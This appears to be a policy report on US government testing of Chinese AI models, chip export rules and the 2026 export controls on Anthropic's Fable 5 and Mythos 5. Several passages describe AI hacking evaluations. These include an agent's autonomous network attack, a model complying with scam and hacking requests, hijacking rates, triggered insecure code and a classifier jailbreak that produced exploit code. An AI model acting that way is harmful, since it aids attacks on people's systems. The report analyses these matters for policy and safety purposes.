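Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from near zero to about 45 percent. But one success showed that the model could attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network with good security would be harder to attack.

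Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The centers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions had them on. The scores therefore understate how useful Kimi K3 was to a criminal compared with its American rivals. UK AISI had explained earlier that month that it measured the lag because the lag is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download the same hacking ability without safeguards.

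The assessment does not give a lag in months for Kimi K3 or update CAISI's estimate for V4, which covered five fields. It charts hacking ability over time, but Kimi K3's position on the chart is based only on ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than the others. The centers called the whole assessment preliminary and said that the way they had to host the model limited which tests they could run.

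### How Commerce publicized it

Commerce published the assessment on NIST's website a week after the model's release, despite a June order for the center to stop publishing. Unlike the DeepSeek announcement of September 2025, the page has no statement from Lutnick. It also makes no claim about American dominance, and its tone is technical. Still, the key findings state three times that Kimi K3 performs "significantly below" the leading models. The comparison with GLM-5.2 and the lack of safeguards come after that.

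The press reported the comparison with the United States. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gave the two ExploitBench scores under the headline and noted that the American models were unnamed. Without their names, a reader cannot use their release dates to work out how long ago American models passed Kimi K3's level. A government that wanted to warn companies about the model could have led with its successful attack on a network, or with the fact that anyone would be able to download it within days.

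Kimi K3 looked much stronger outside hacking. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself published, it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). It also came third on Artificial Analysis' index. The joint assessment alone would therefore have given too low an impression of the model as a whole, while Moonshot's list didn't show its weakness in hacking.

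### What a lag can say about chip controls

In the Council on Foreign Relations' collection of responses, *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire, a fellow there, wrote that V4's lag showed that the American lead was holding and that export controls were working. He also wanted to close the remaining loopholes because he thought doing so could extend the lead from months to years.

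Jack Burnham had also recommended stricter controls in 2025, but his reason was the rapid improvement of DeepSeek's models, not their lag. Neither the 2025 scores nor a lag measured in months can settle the argument, because no benchmark measures how long the lag would have been without the controls.

There is no good baseline from before the export controls either. BIS first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Epoch AI's estimates begin in 2023.

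**Chips.** DeepSeek's paper gives enough detail to estimate roughly how much computing V4's training took. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, which is about a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. At a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, 10,000 chips could do that much computing in about four weeks.

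This leaves out the reinforcement learning that followed, as well as failed runs and experiments, which may have used much more. But it suggests that a Chinese company can train a model like V4 despite a shortage of chips. The shortage may do more to limit how many ideas the company can try and how many customers it can serve. McGuire reports that DeepSeek admitted it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. That admission is more direct evidence of a chip shortage than any benchmark score, and a lag in capability does not reflect it.

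As with the earlier models, it is unclear which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. US officials have asserted that they were smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies are not allowed to buy, and DeepSeek's paper does not name the chips. If the officials are right, the lag might have been longer had BIS fully enforced the export controls.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American officials and companies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of doing this on a large scale without permission, and the House Homeland Security Committee concluded in November 2026 that much of China's apparent progress rests on it. Distillation would shorten the lag and a lack of chips would lengthen it, so the eight-month lag could, for example, be a twelve-month disadvantage from chips less four months gained by distillation. In that case, stopping distillation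 would lengthen the lag even if the chip rules stayed the same.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that copying could explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable and of having access to export-controlled Nvidia GB300 chips. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking help, so a model trained on Fable's answers would learn a lot about programming but little about writing attacks. This is plausible, but it does not explain V4's low scores on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, since American developers have no reason to block puzzles or requests to translate a program.

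Developers can also lower a model's hacking score on purpose. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that when Moonshot released the next version, K3.1 Pro, in October, it described how it had reduced the model's ability to write working attacks. There is no sign that Moonshot had done this to K3, but once developers start removing a skill deliberately, a test of that skill no longer measures how far behind they are.

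The release of K3.1 Pro was a rough test of how much Chinese developers depended on copying. After American companies strengthened their defenses against copying, Chinese companies went more than two months without a major new model. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) wrote in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that many observers took this gap as proof of copying. He saw K3.1 Pro, which reached fourth place on Artificial Analysis' index, as the best counterexample, and cited Moonshot's claim that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

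*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) explains that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. This weakens the counterexample, because K3.1 Pro would retain anything K3 had learned by copying. According to Maier, Moonshot attributed the improvement to substantially more computing for reinforcement learning. If so, the episode suggests that chips mattered, and that by October Moonshot had enough of them to make progress.

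Having fewer experienced researchers may also put Chinese developers further behind, while using computing more efficiently may narrow the gap. V4's design suggests that DeepSeek uses computing efficiently. The company reports that, for very long inputs, V4 needs only 27 percent as much computing per token as its previous model. France's Mistral could serve as a comparison because it faces no American chip restrictions of this kind. If its models trail by as much as DeepSeek's, chips can't be the whole explanation, though Mistral may also have less money to spend on them.

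The table lists data that would help to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Too few or too slow chips | Chinese and American models trained with equal computing perform about equally | The type and number of chips and the total operations behind each model, including experiments |
| Copying | Chinese progress slows after American developers block it, mostly in skills that a model can learn from another's answers | Developers' records of suspicious accounts, and scores on held-out tests before and after each block |
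| Talent | Laboratories with similar chips get different results, and results change when researchers move | Scores, computing budgets and staff for each laboratory |
| Methods | One country's models need less computing for the same score | Published methods that outsiders can repeat on small models |

Commerce already has some of this information. BIS has license applications, reports from chip sellers and the files of its smuggling investigations, and the center has comparable scores for dozens of models. A joint study could test whether Chinese laboratories that obtained more advanced chips later released better models, and measure how long that took. The study would need classified information about which laboratory received which chips, so the public might never see the results. CAISI's evaluation of V4 and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 contain no such analysis, do not discuss export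 controls and do not mention BIS.

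## August 2025 to November 2026: Commerce decisions on chips and Chinese models

While the center tested Chinese models, the Trump administration was changing the rules on the chips that Chinese developers wanted. Between August 2025 and January 2026, it allowed sales of two Nvidia chips to China. In November 2026, it restricted renting chips to Chinese companies in other countries.

### The H20 and the H200

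Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the limits that BIS had set for exports to China in 2023. The chip scores about 2,400 on BIS's measure of processing performance, compared with roughly 15,800 for an H100. But its memory is fast, so it is much better at running finished models than at training new ones. In April 2025 Commerce told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, which halted sales. In August the administration agreed to license the sales, and Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of the revenue from them.

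The Bureau of Industry and Security issued news releases that August on steel tariffs, Syria and foreign-owned chip factories in China, but none on the H20. Lutnick had argued for the sales in July, saying that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that Chinese developers would keep depending on American technology. The payment is unrelated to what Chinese models can do. It also appears to conflict with the 2018 export control act, which forbids fees for license applications.

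On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the government taking 25 percent this time. The H200 has more memory than the H100 and the same processing performance, which by BIS's measure is nearly seven times that of the H20. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said sales under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

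Whether he is right depends largely on what Chinese developers would use otherwise. If they could get enough chips from Huawei, selling them H200s would do the United States little harm and take business from a rival. If they are short of chips of every kind, each H200 adds to what they can train and run. DeepSeek's shortage of chips for running V4 Pro is evidence for the second possibility.

### What an exporter must show to sell an H200

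The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. The rule covers chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Both limits are slightly above the figures for AMD's MI325X, about 20,900 and 6,000, which BIS gives as an example alongside the H200. BIS seems to have based the limits on products already on sale rather than on an estimate of what a Chinese developer could train with them.

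An exporter gets a case-by-case review, instead of a likely denial, only if it meets these conditions:

- The sale does not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for the US market.
- The chips sent to China add up to no more than half the processing performance that American customers have received from the same product.
- No military, military intelligence or weapons program will use the chips, either on site or by renting them.
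- The buyer screens its customers, and the exporter describes the buyer's physical security and lists any intended renters from China, Russia and six other places.
- If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers will pass on model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed on the license, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent laboratory checks every shipment before it leaves the United States.

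The limit on quantity is generous. If American customers had received a million H200s, Nvidia could send up to 500,000 to China, about ten times the quota that Biden's Diffusion Framework would have given each country in its middle group. The limit is meant to protect American supply. It rises with Nvidia's US sales and does not depend on how capable Chinese models become.

Read literally, the condition on weights would stop a Chinese developer that rents H200s from releasing an open-weight model, because anyone could download the weights. BIS does not say whether it intended this. Either way, the condition would be hard to enforce, since testers generally can't tell from a model which chips trained it.

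"Third-party testing" in this rule means testing chips, not AI models. The laboratory measures a chip's processing performance, memory bandwidth, the speed of its connections to other chips, and the capacity of the memory packaged with it. The laboratory certifies that these match the license application, which should catch an exporter who ships something more powerful than it described. It may test a sample from each batch. It must have its headquarters in the United States and no stake in the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. NIST has long accredited private testing laboratories in other fields, but BIS wrote its own qualifications for these laboratories and did not require accreditation.

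BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations outside China. A Chinese company could therefore get H200s more easily for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Singapore. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licenses for advanced chips, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

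The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave some other buyers easier terms. On July 10 it announced that the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies could receive advanced chips in that country without a license. BIS cited the country's military partnership with the United States, its commitment to preventing diversion, and its promise of matching investments in American data centers.

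### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

A developer can train a model on chips it rents over the internet. BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. On January 12, 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS regulate this remote access directly, as *House passes Remote Access Security Act to limit adversaries remote access* (2026) describes.

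BIS eventually acted without that bill, by attaching the restriction to the chips. Its rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- Anyone who exports advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement also applies if someone later puts the chips to this use.
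- "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. Linked data centers count as one.
- Data centers that already provide this much to such companies have 90 days, or until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions".
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license, with an exception for buyers whose headquarters are in the United States.

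The threshold comes to about 760 H100s. With that many chips, a training run like the main one for DeepSeek V4 would take about a year, and one at the old reporting threshold of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips to serve a fair number of customers or train smaller models. It could also try to split a large training run among several unconnected data centers, each below the limit, but this would be slow because chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly.

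The rule is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

BIS wrote in the rule that the restrictions would make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Lutnick added the five countries because he had found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would pass chips on.

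A scandal at Nvidia had increased the pressure on Commerce. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier, after reports about his ties to Alice Huang of Megaspeed, a Chinese company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the affair, though officials had been working on it for some time. Before the rule's release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described it as a way for the department to answer its critics. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called it "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026).

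BIS also used the rule to formally repeal most of the Diffusion Framework, which it had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier. The repeal removed the entry for AI model weights from the list of controlled items, five months after Commerce put export controls on two Anthropic models.

### Whether the center had a say on chips

| Decision | Who made it, on the public record | What the center had published on Chinese models by then |
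|---|---|---|
| H20 licenses, August 2025 | The President, in an agreement with Nvidia | Nothing |
| H200 sales, December 8, 2025 | The President | The DeepSeek evaluation |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | BIS, with other departments reviewing each license | Also the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Chips for the Emirates, July 2026 | Commerce | Also the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | The Treasury and the National Security Council | Also the joint assessment of Kimi K3 |

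There is no public sign that anyone asked the center before any of these decisions. The H200 rule does not mention the center or NIST, and neither do BIS's announcements of the Emirates decision and the remote-access rule. The timing of the H200 decision also suggests that the center was not consulted. The center tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, in November 2025, but it published the results on December 12, four days after Trump's announcement. Officials may have seen the results in advance, but they never cited them.

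The terms of the decisions don't show the center's influence either. They concern revenue, supply, customers, investment and chip specifications. BIS could have used the center's evidence, for example by lowering the limit on H200 sales if the capability lag fell below six months, or by explaining its threshold of 12 million with an estimate of what a Chinese developer could train below it. The H200 rule contains no such provision or explanation. It also doesn't require consulting the center on licenses. It leaves those decisions to "BIS and reviewing agencies", and under the normal procedure the reviewing agencies are Defense, Energy and State.

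The center could publish unwelcome findings during this period, such as its result on V4's low cost. But it published nothing on the question that mattered most for Commerce's chip decisions, which was whether H200 sales would help Chinese developers catch up.

The last row of the table is the most surprising. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's advisers on foreign policy and defense. Export rules often involve several departments, but BIS would normally write them. If officials outside Commerce write the most important chip rule of the year, it matters much less that the center and BIS share a department. The center may still have had some influence, since it works with the White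 House and the intelligence agencies and could have reached the Council through them, but a testing office in any department could do the same.

### The department as a seller of AI

Commerce also helps companies sell American AI abroad. In July 2025 Trump ordered it to set up the American AI Exports Program, which promotes "full-stack" packages of chips, models, applications and standards to allies and partners. Groups of companies propose the packages. The Secretary of Commerce consults State, Defense, Energy and the White House science office, then chooses priority packages, which get better access to federal financing, according to Cassidy Levy's *Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* (2025).

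In October 2025 Commerce asked companies how it should define an AI stack, evaluate its components and judge the proposals. The center would be a natural choice to compare the models in competing packages, but neither it nor NIST is among the agencies that the Secretary must consult.

Commerce is also setting up an office in San Francisco as the main point of contact for companies that want government help with exports. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* describes staff there and in embassies around the world who will introduce American companies to "trusted foreign buyers". (In autumn 2026 the administration began to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence".) Despite the similar name, this office does no testing.

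The sales program fits the chip rules fairly well. Under the November rule, a data center company headquartered in the United States can still get chips for Malaysia without the new license, while a Malaysian company can't. This is close to Lutnick's June 2025 proposal that American companies run the data centers that allies pay for.

The program creates a conflict of interest for the center. If its testers found that a model in a priority package was easy to hijack, the finding would be useful to a foreign buyer but embarrassing to the Secretary, who chose the package and also oversees the center. A finding that a Chinese model is weak would help sell the same package. The center could serve the program without falsifying anything, by publishing its results on Chinese models and keeping those on American models private.

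The department arguably also has a long-term commercial reason to let the center publish bad results for American models. Lutnick himself had suggested that a government test can help sell a product, but it can do so only if buyers trust the tester. The benefit of that trust comes slowly and is spread over many companies, however, while one bad result can hurt a particular sale.

There is no public evidence that the program has changed any of the center's results. When the center published its finding on V4's low cost, Commerce had already been promoting American packages for months.

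### Chinese models inside American companies

By the summer of 2026, American companies' use of Chinese models had become a second problem for the administration. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported in July that many companies preferred these models to the more powerful but more expensive ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. Export controls do little to keep American companies from adopting foreign models, because they restrict what leaves the country.

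Opinions differed on whether this was a problem. Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that companies should use excellent open-source models. Nvidia had an interest in this because it sells the chips that run them.

In August a researcher at the Center for a New American Security argued against both banning Chinese models and ignoring them in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). The article calls for building up evidence so that government and industry can manage the risks. It also calls for the United States to "go on offense" against Chinese developers, who, according to the article, rely on smuggled chips, rented data centers abroad and copying from American models. The November rule later addressed the rented data centers.

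As evidence of the danger, the proposal cites the five reports on Chinese open-weight models that the center had published since January 2025, including a finding that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams. Testing models before restricting them would make the center's work a basis for government decisions, which it had not been for any of the chip decisions.

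The center was small for such a role. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, told the House select committee in April that it had 20 to 30 full-time employees and had received $30 million in total since 2023 (Mahmood 2026, *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). The June 2025 statement and the AI Action Plan alone had given it at least 21 tasks, about one per employee. Mahmood suggested funding it at $50 million to $100 million a year and making it the "first line of defense" against China's efforts to overtake the United States in AI.

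### What a ban on a Chinese model would involve

Commerce could act against Chinese models through its ICTS authority, the power to keep foreign adversaries' information technology out of the US market. It would have to find that the technology came from a company under a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction and posed an undue risk of sabotage, an undue risk to critical infrastructure, or an unacceptable risk to national security. The executive order behind the authority does not list NIST among those Commerce must consult, but nothing prevents Commerce from using evidence from its own testers.

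The closest precedent is Commerce's ban on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. In June 2024 Commerce barred it from selling software to Americans and, from that September, from updating the copies they already had. Commerce reasoned that the Russian government could give the company orders, that antivirus software has deep access to customers' data, and that Kaspersky could use updates to install malicious code or could withhold updates.

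This reasoning applies well to DeepSeek's app and online service, which the company can change at any time, but much less well to downloaded weights, which send no data to DeepSeek and change only if the user installs a new version. For the weights, Commerce would have to show that the danger was there from the start, and it would need the center to do so.

The center's findings would be useful to different degrees:

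- A backdoor would be the strongest evidence, because it would show intent to sabotage. The center's published results on DeepSeek did not report one.
- The high rate of hijacking shows a real danger to companies that run agents. But it is a weakness, not a sign of Chinese government control, and an American model could have it too.
- Skill at hacking matters mostly because of what criminals and foreign governments could do with the model. A ban on American customers wouldn't stop them.
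- The scores for Communist Party narratives would be the riskiest evidence to use in court.

If Commerce banned a model because of what it says about Taiwan, opponents could argue that the government was suppressing an opinion. In 2020 Commerce tried to ban two Chinese apps, WeChat and TikTok, under the emergency powers on which its ICTS authority also rests, but judges blocked both bans. The WeChat judge found serious First Amendment questions, and judges in the TikTok cases cited a provision of the emergency powers law that protects the exchange of "informational materials". The Supreme Court upheld a later law against TikTok in January 2025, but it relied on the government's concern about data collection, and Congress had passed that law specifically for apps under foreign control.

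It is less clear whether model weights themselves count as speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley*, a case about export controls on encryption, that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are numbers that a computer produced, and nobody can read them as an argument. But people use models to get information and to write, so a ban would affect their speech even if the weights had no protection.

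An article in Foreign Policy (2024) criticized the executive branch's power to ban Chinese technology as vague and easy to abuse, and warned that it gives Beijing a pretext to restrict American exports to China, then worth $154 billion. Requiring the government to publish test results before a ban would answer part of this criticism, because companies and courts could check its reasons.

### The House report of November 2026

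On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China published their investigation of American companies that use Chinese models. The committees began the investigation in April with a letter to Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). They also examined Airbnb and DoorDash.

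The committees compared the spread of these models with that of equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the two companies in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee expects models to be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Replacing such a model can take months.

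The comparison is partly convincing because it explains why officials would want to act before Chinese models are inside thousands of products. But nobody can recall weights that people have already copied, whereas a government can find and remove a radio on a tower. The committees also cite an example from South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that used a DeepSeek model. No rule about which models American companies may use would have prevented these break-ins.

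The committees used government test results to show that the danger was growing. NIST had identified the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer, as the best open-weight model at hacking so far. An American developer reported in September that the model could build complete attacks by itself at about the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted five months earlier because of its hacking ability. The committees concluded that it was no longer safe to assume that Chinese models were six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Five months is only slightly less than six, but the gap in hacking had probably narrowed quickly, because the center had found in May that DeepSeek V4 was especially weak in that field.

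In this case, at least, an official argument for restrictions included test results from the center's parent agency. The results reached Congress through its own investigation, not through BIS.

The report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of them:

- support American open-weight models that can compete with the Chinese ones
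- set a standard for where models come from, and have suppliers list the models inside their products
- keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- evaluate Chinese models systematically

The last of these describes much of what the center already does, though Smalley does not report who would do it. The work may be hard, because the committees also found that Chinese models' behavior can differ in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". Evaluators would need to look for dangers that appear only in particular circumstances, such as code that becomes less secure when a request mentions Tibet. This takes more time and staff than running a fixed set of benchmarks.

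By early December 2026 these were still recommendations, and BIS had announced no ICTS action against a Chinese model. Zhipu was on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can sell to Zhipu but doesn't restrict them from downloading its models.

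## June 2026: export controls on two Anthropic models

For 18 days in June 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two American AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic, which had released them three days before the controls began, needed a license to let any foreign national use them. The decision depended on how well a model's safeguards worked, which the center tests, whereas the government's chip decisions had depended on revenue, supply and customers.

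### The launch on June 9

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9 and explained that they are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organizations that defend software and infrastructure, and it lacked some safeguards so that they could use its hacking skills to find flaws. The general public got Fable 5, which was protected mainly by classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation. When a classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead.

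A user who fully bypassed the hacking classifiers would have the abilities of Mythos 5. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behavior, while a narrow one unlocks only something specific. Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the safeguards for a reward, and none found a universal jailbreak. UK AISI made some progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic warned that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible.

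It is less clear who tested the safeguards for the US government. The launch announcement names UK AISI but not the center. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published three days later, adds that "the US government" took part in testing in the weeks before launch, but doesn't name an office. The center is the most likely candidate because it had had a testing agreement with Anthropic since 2024. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* also says the center and UK AISI had found weaknesses in earlier versions of such classifiers.

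But other agencies may have been involved. A week before the launch, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, the order shared the testing among several national security agencies instead of giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the lead role.

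Axios reported in *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, also described the model as "reviewed and cleared". If an official approved the release, the approval had no legal force, because the review was voluntary.

### From Amazon's finding to the letter

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 and found a way around its safeguards. They got the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

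On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials, who told him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies, according to Fortune (2026). The finding that led to the controls came from a private company and reached the government through the White House and the Treasury, not through the center.

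Over the next 24 hours, officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes several tense calls between the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and officials including Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

On Friday, June 12, at Trump's direction, Lutnick called Amodei and told him to expect a letter imposing export controls. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm. Amodei called back that night after realizing he would have to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison was sending Fable 5 a greeting every minute that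 evening, and his published log (Willison, 2026) shows that the model stopped answering at 9:59 pm, about four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

The administration and Anthropic give very different accounts of those 24 hours. The administration's account comes from anonymous officials in Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) and from David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI chief. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's version, which he based on conversations with people inside and outside government. Anthropic's account comes from its own statements and an unnamed source close to the company.

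| | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak | Serious, because it gave access to the hacking abilities of Mythos | Narrow, and useful only for finding a few minor flaws that people already knew about |
| What officials asked for | Fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, with no details of the problem |
| How the company responded | Amodei refused, and the company brushed off the concerns | The company never refused to fix anything and contacted the White House within 15 minutes |

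Concern about Chinese access may also have motivated the controls. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion was a reason for the controls, fixing Fable 5's safeguards would not have addressed it, because Mythos already lacked some of those safeguards.

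### How serious the jailbreak was

Outsiders can test how dangerous the jailbreak was, though they can't determine what Amodei and the officials said on the phone. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it gave the tasks from Amazon's report to other models. Several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models, could also write code that exploited one of the flaws.

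Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but others could check it. Cybersecurity experts told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same problem, and Jassy's remark to Bessent about all the leading models suggests that he would have partly agreed.

The comparison shows that what Amazon had obtained was available elsewhere, but not how much more someone could have obtained with the same method. A jailbreak that works for simple flaws might also work for difficult ones, which Fable 5 is much better at finding than Haiku 4.5. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. The center could have checked this independently by trying the method on harder tasks and running the same tasks on other companies' models.

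Developers and governments had no agreed standard for how bad a jailbreak must be before someone acts. After the episode, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed four criteria, which give mixed results for Amazon's finding:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already available. By Anthropic's comparison, the gain was close to zero.
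- Breadth is the number of different attacks it helps with. Anthropic says the jailbreak worked for one routine kind of task. Fox Business reports that it opened the model's full hacking abilities, which would make it very broad.
- Ease of weaponization is how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. A demonstration against one flaw is some way short of an attack, but this is hard to judge from the public accounts.
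- Discoverability is how easily other people could find the method. Amazon reported it within two days of the public launch, which suggests that other experts could have found it quickly too, unless Amazon had started earlier.

NIST normally writes standards like this and could have brought the companies together before the dispute. Without a standard, officials and Anthropic could disagree about whether the same demonstration justified shutting down the model.

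### What the government tested before it acted

A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was apparent that the issue needed attention. It is unclear which agency ran them, or whether it finished before the letter went out.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made the most direct statement about the center at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about reports that Jassy had prompted the controls. Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns, but said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." When she pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessing models was the job of another part of Commerce, and named the center, according to S&P Global (2026).

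Kessler's answer shows that BIS's leader regards the center as the department's technical expert on models, a role not set out in any export rule. But he was describing how Commerce divides the work, and he did not say that the center had examined Amazon's finding before June 12 or recommended the controls. If the center had tested Fable 5 before the launch, it could have relied on what it already knew about the model. It had about a day to examine the new finding, which is probably enough time to reproduce one jailbreak but not much for comparing several models on harder tasks.

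Lutnick shared no such evidence with Anthropic. His letter gave no reason the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. Anthropic said on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

### How an export rule reached users in the United States

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, a private notice that lets Commerce require one company to get a license immediately. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the 2018 export control act that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a BIS regulation that allows a license requirement when there is an unacceptable risk of an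 item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick told Amodei that officials feared the two models would reach such services, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The letter reached Americans in several steps:

1. Commerce treated the models as something that export law covers.
2. It treated letting a person use a model over the internet as an export to that person.
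3. Export law also covers "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore needed a license for foreign users in the United States and for its own foreign employees.
4. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans, so it shut out both.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Lawyers saw problems with several of the steps. The 2018 act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify that item. The BIS definition mentions "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996.

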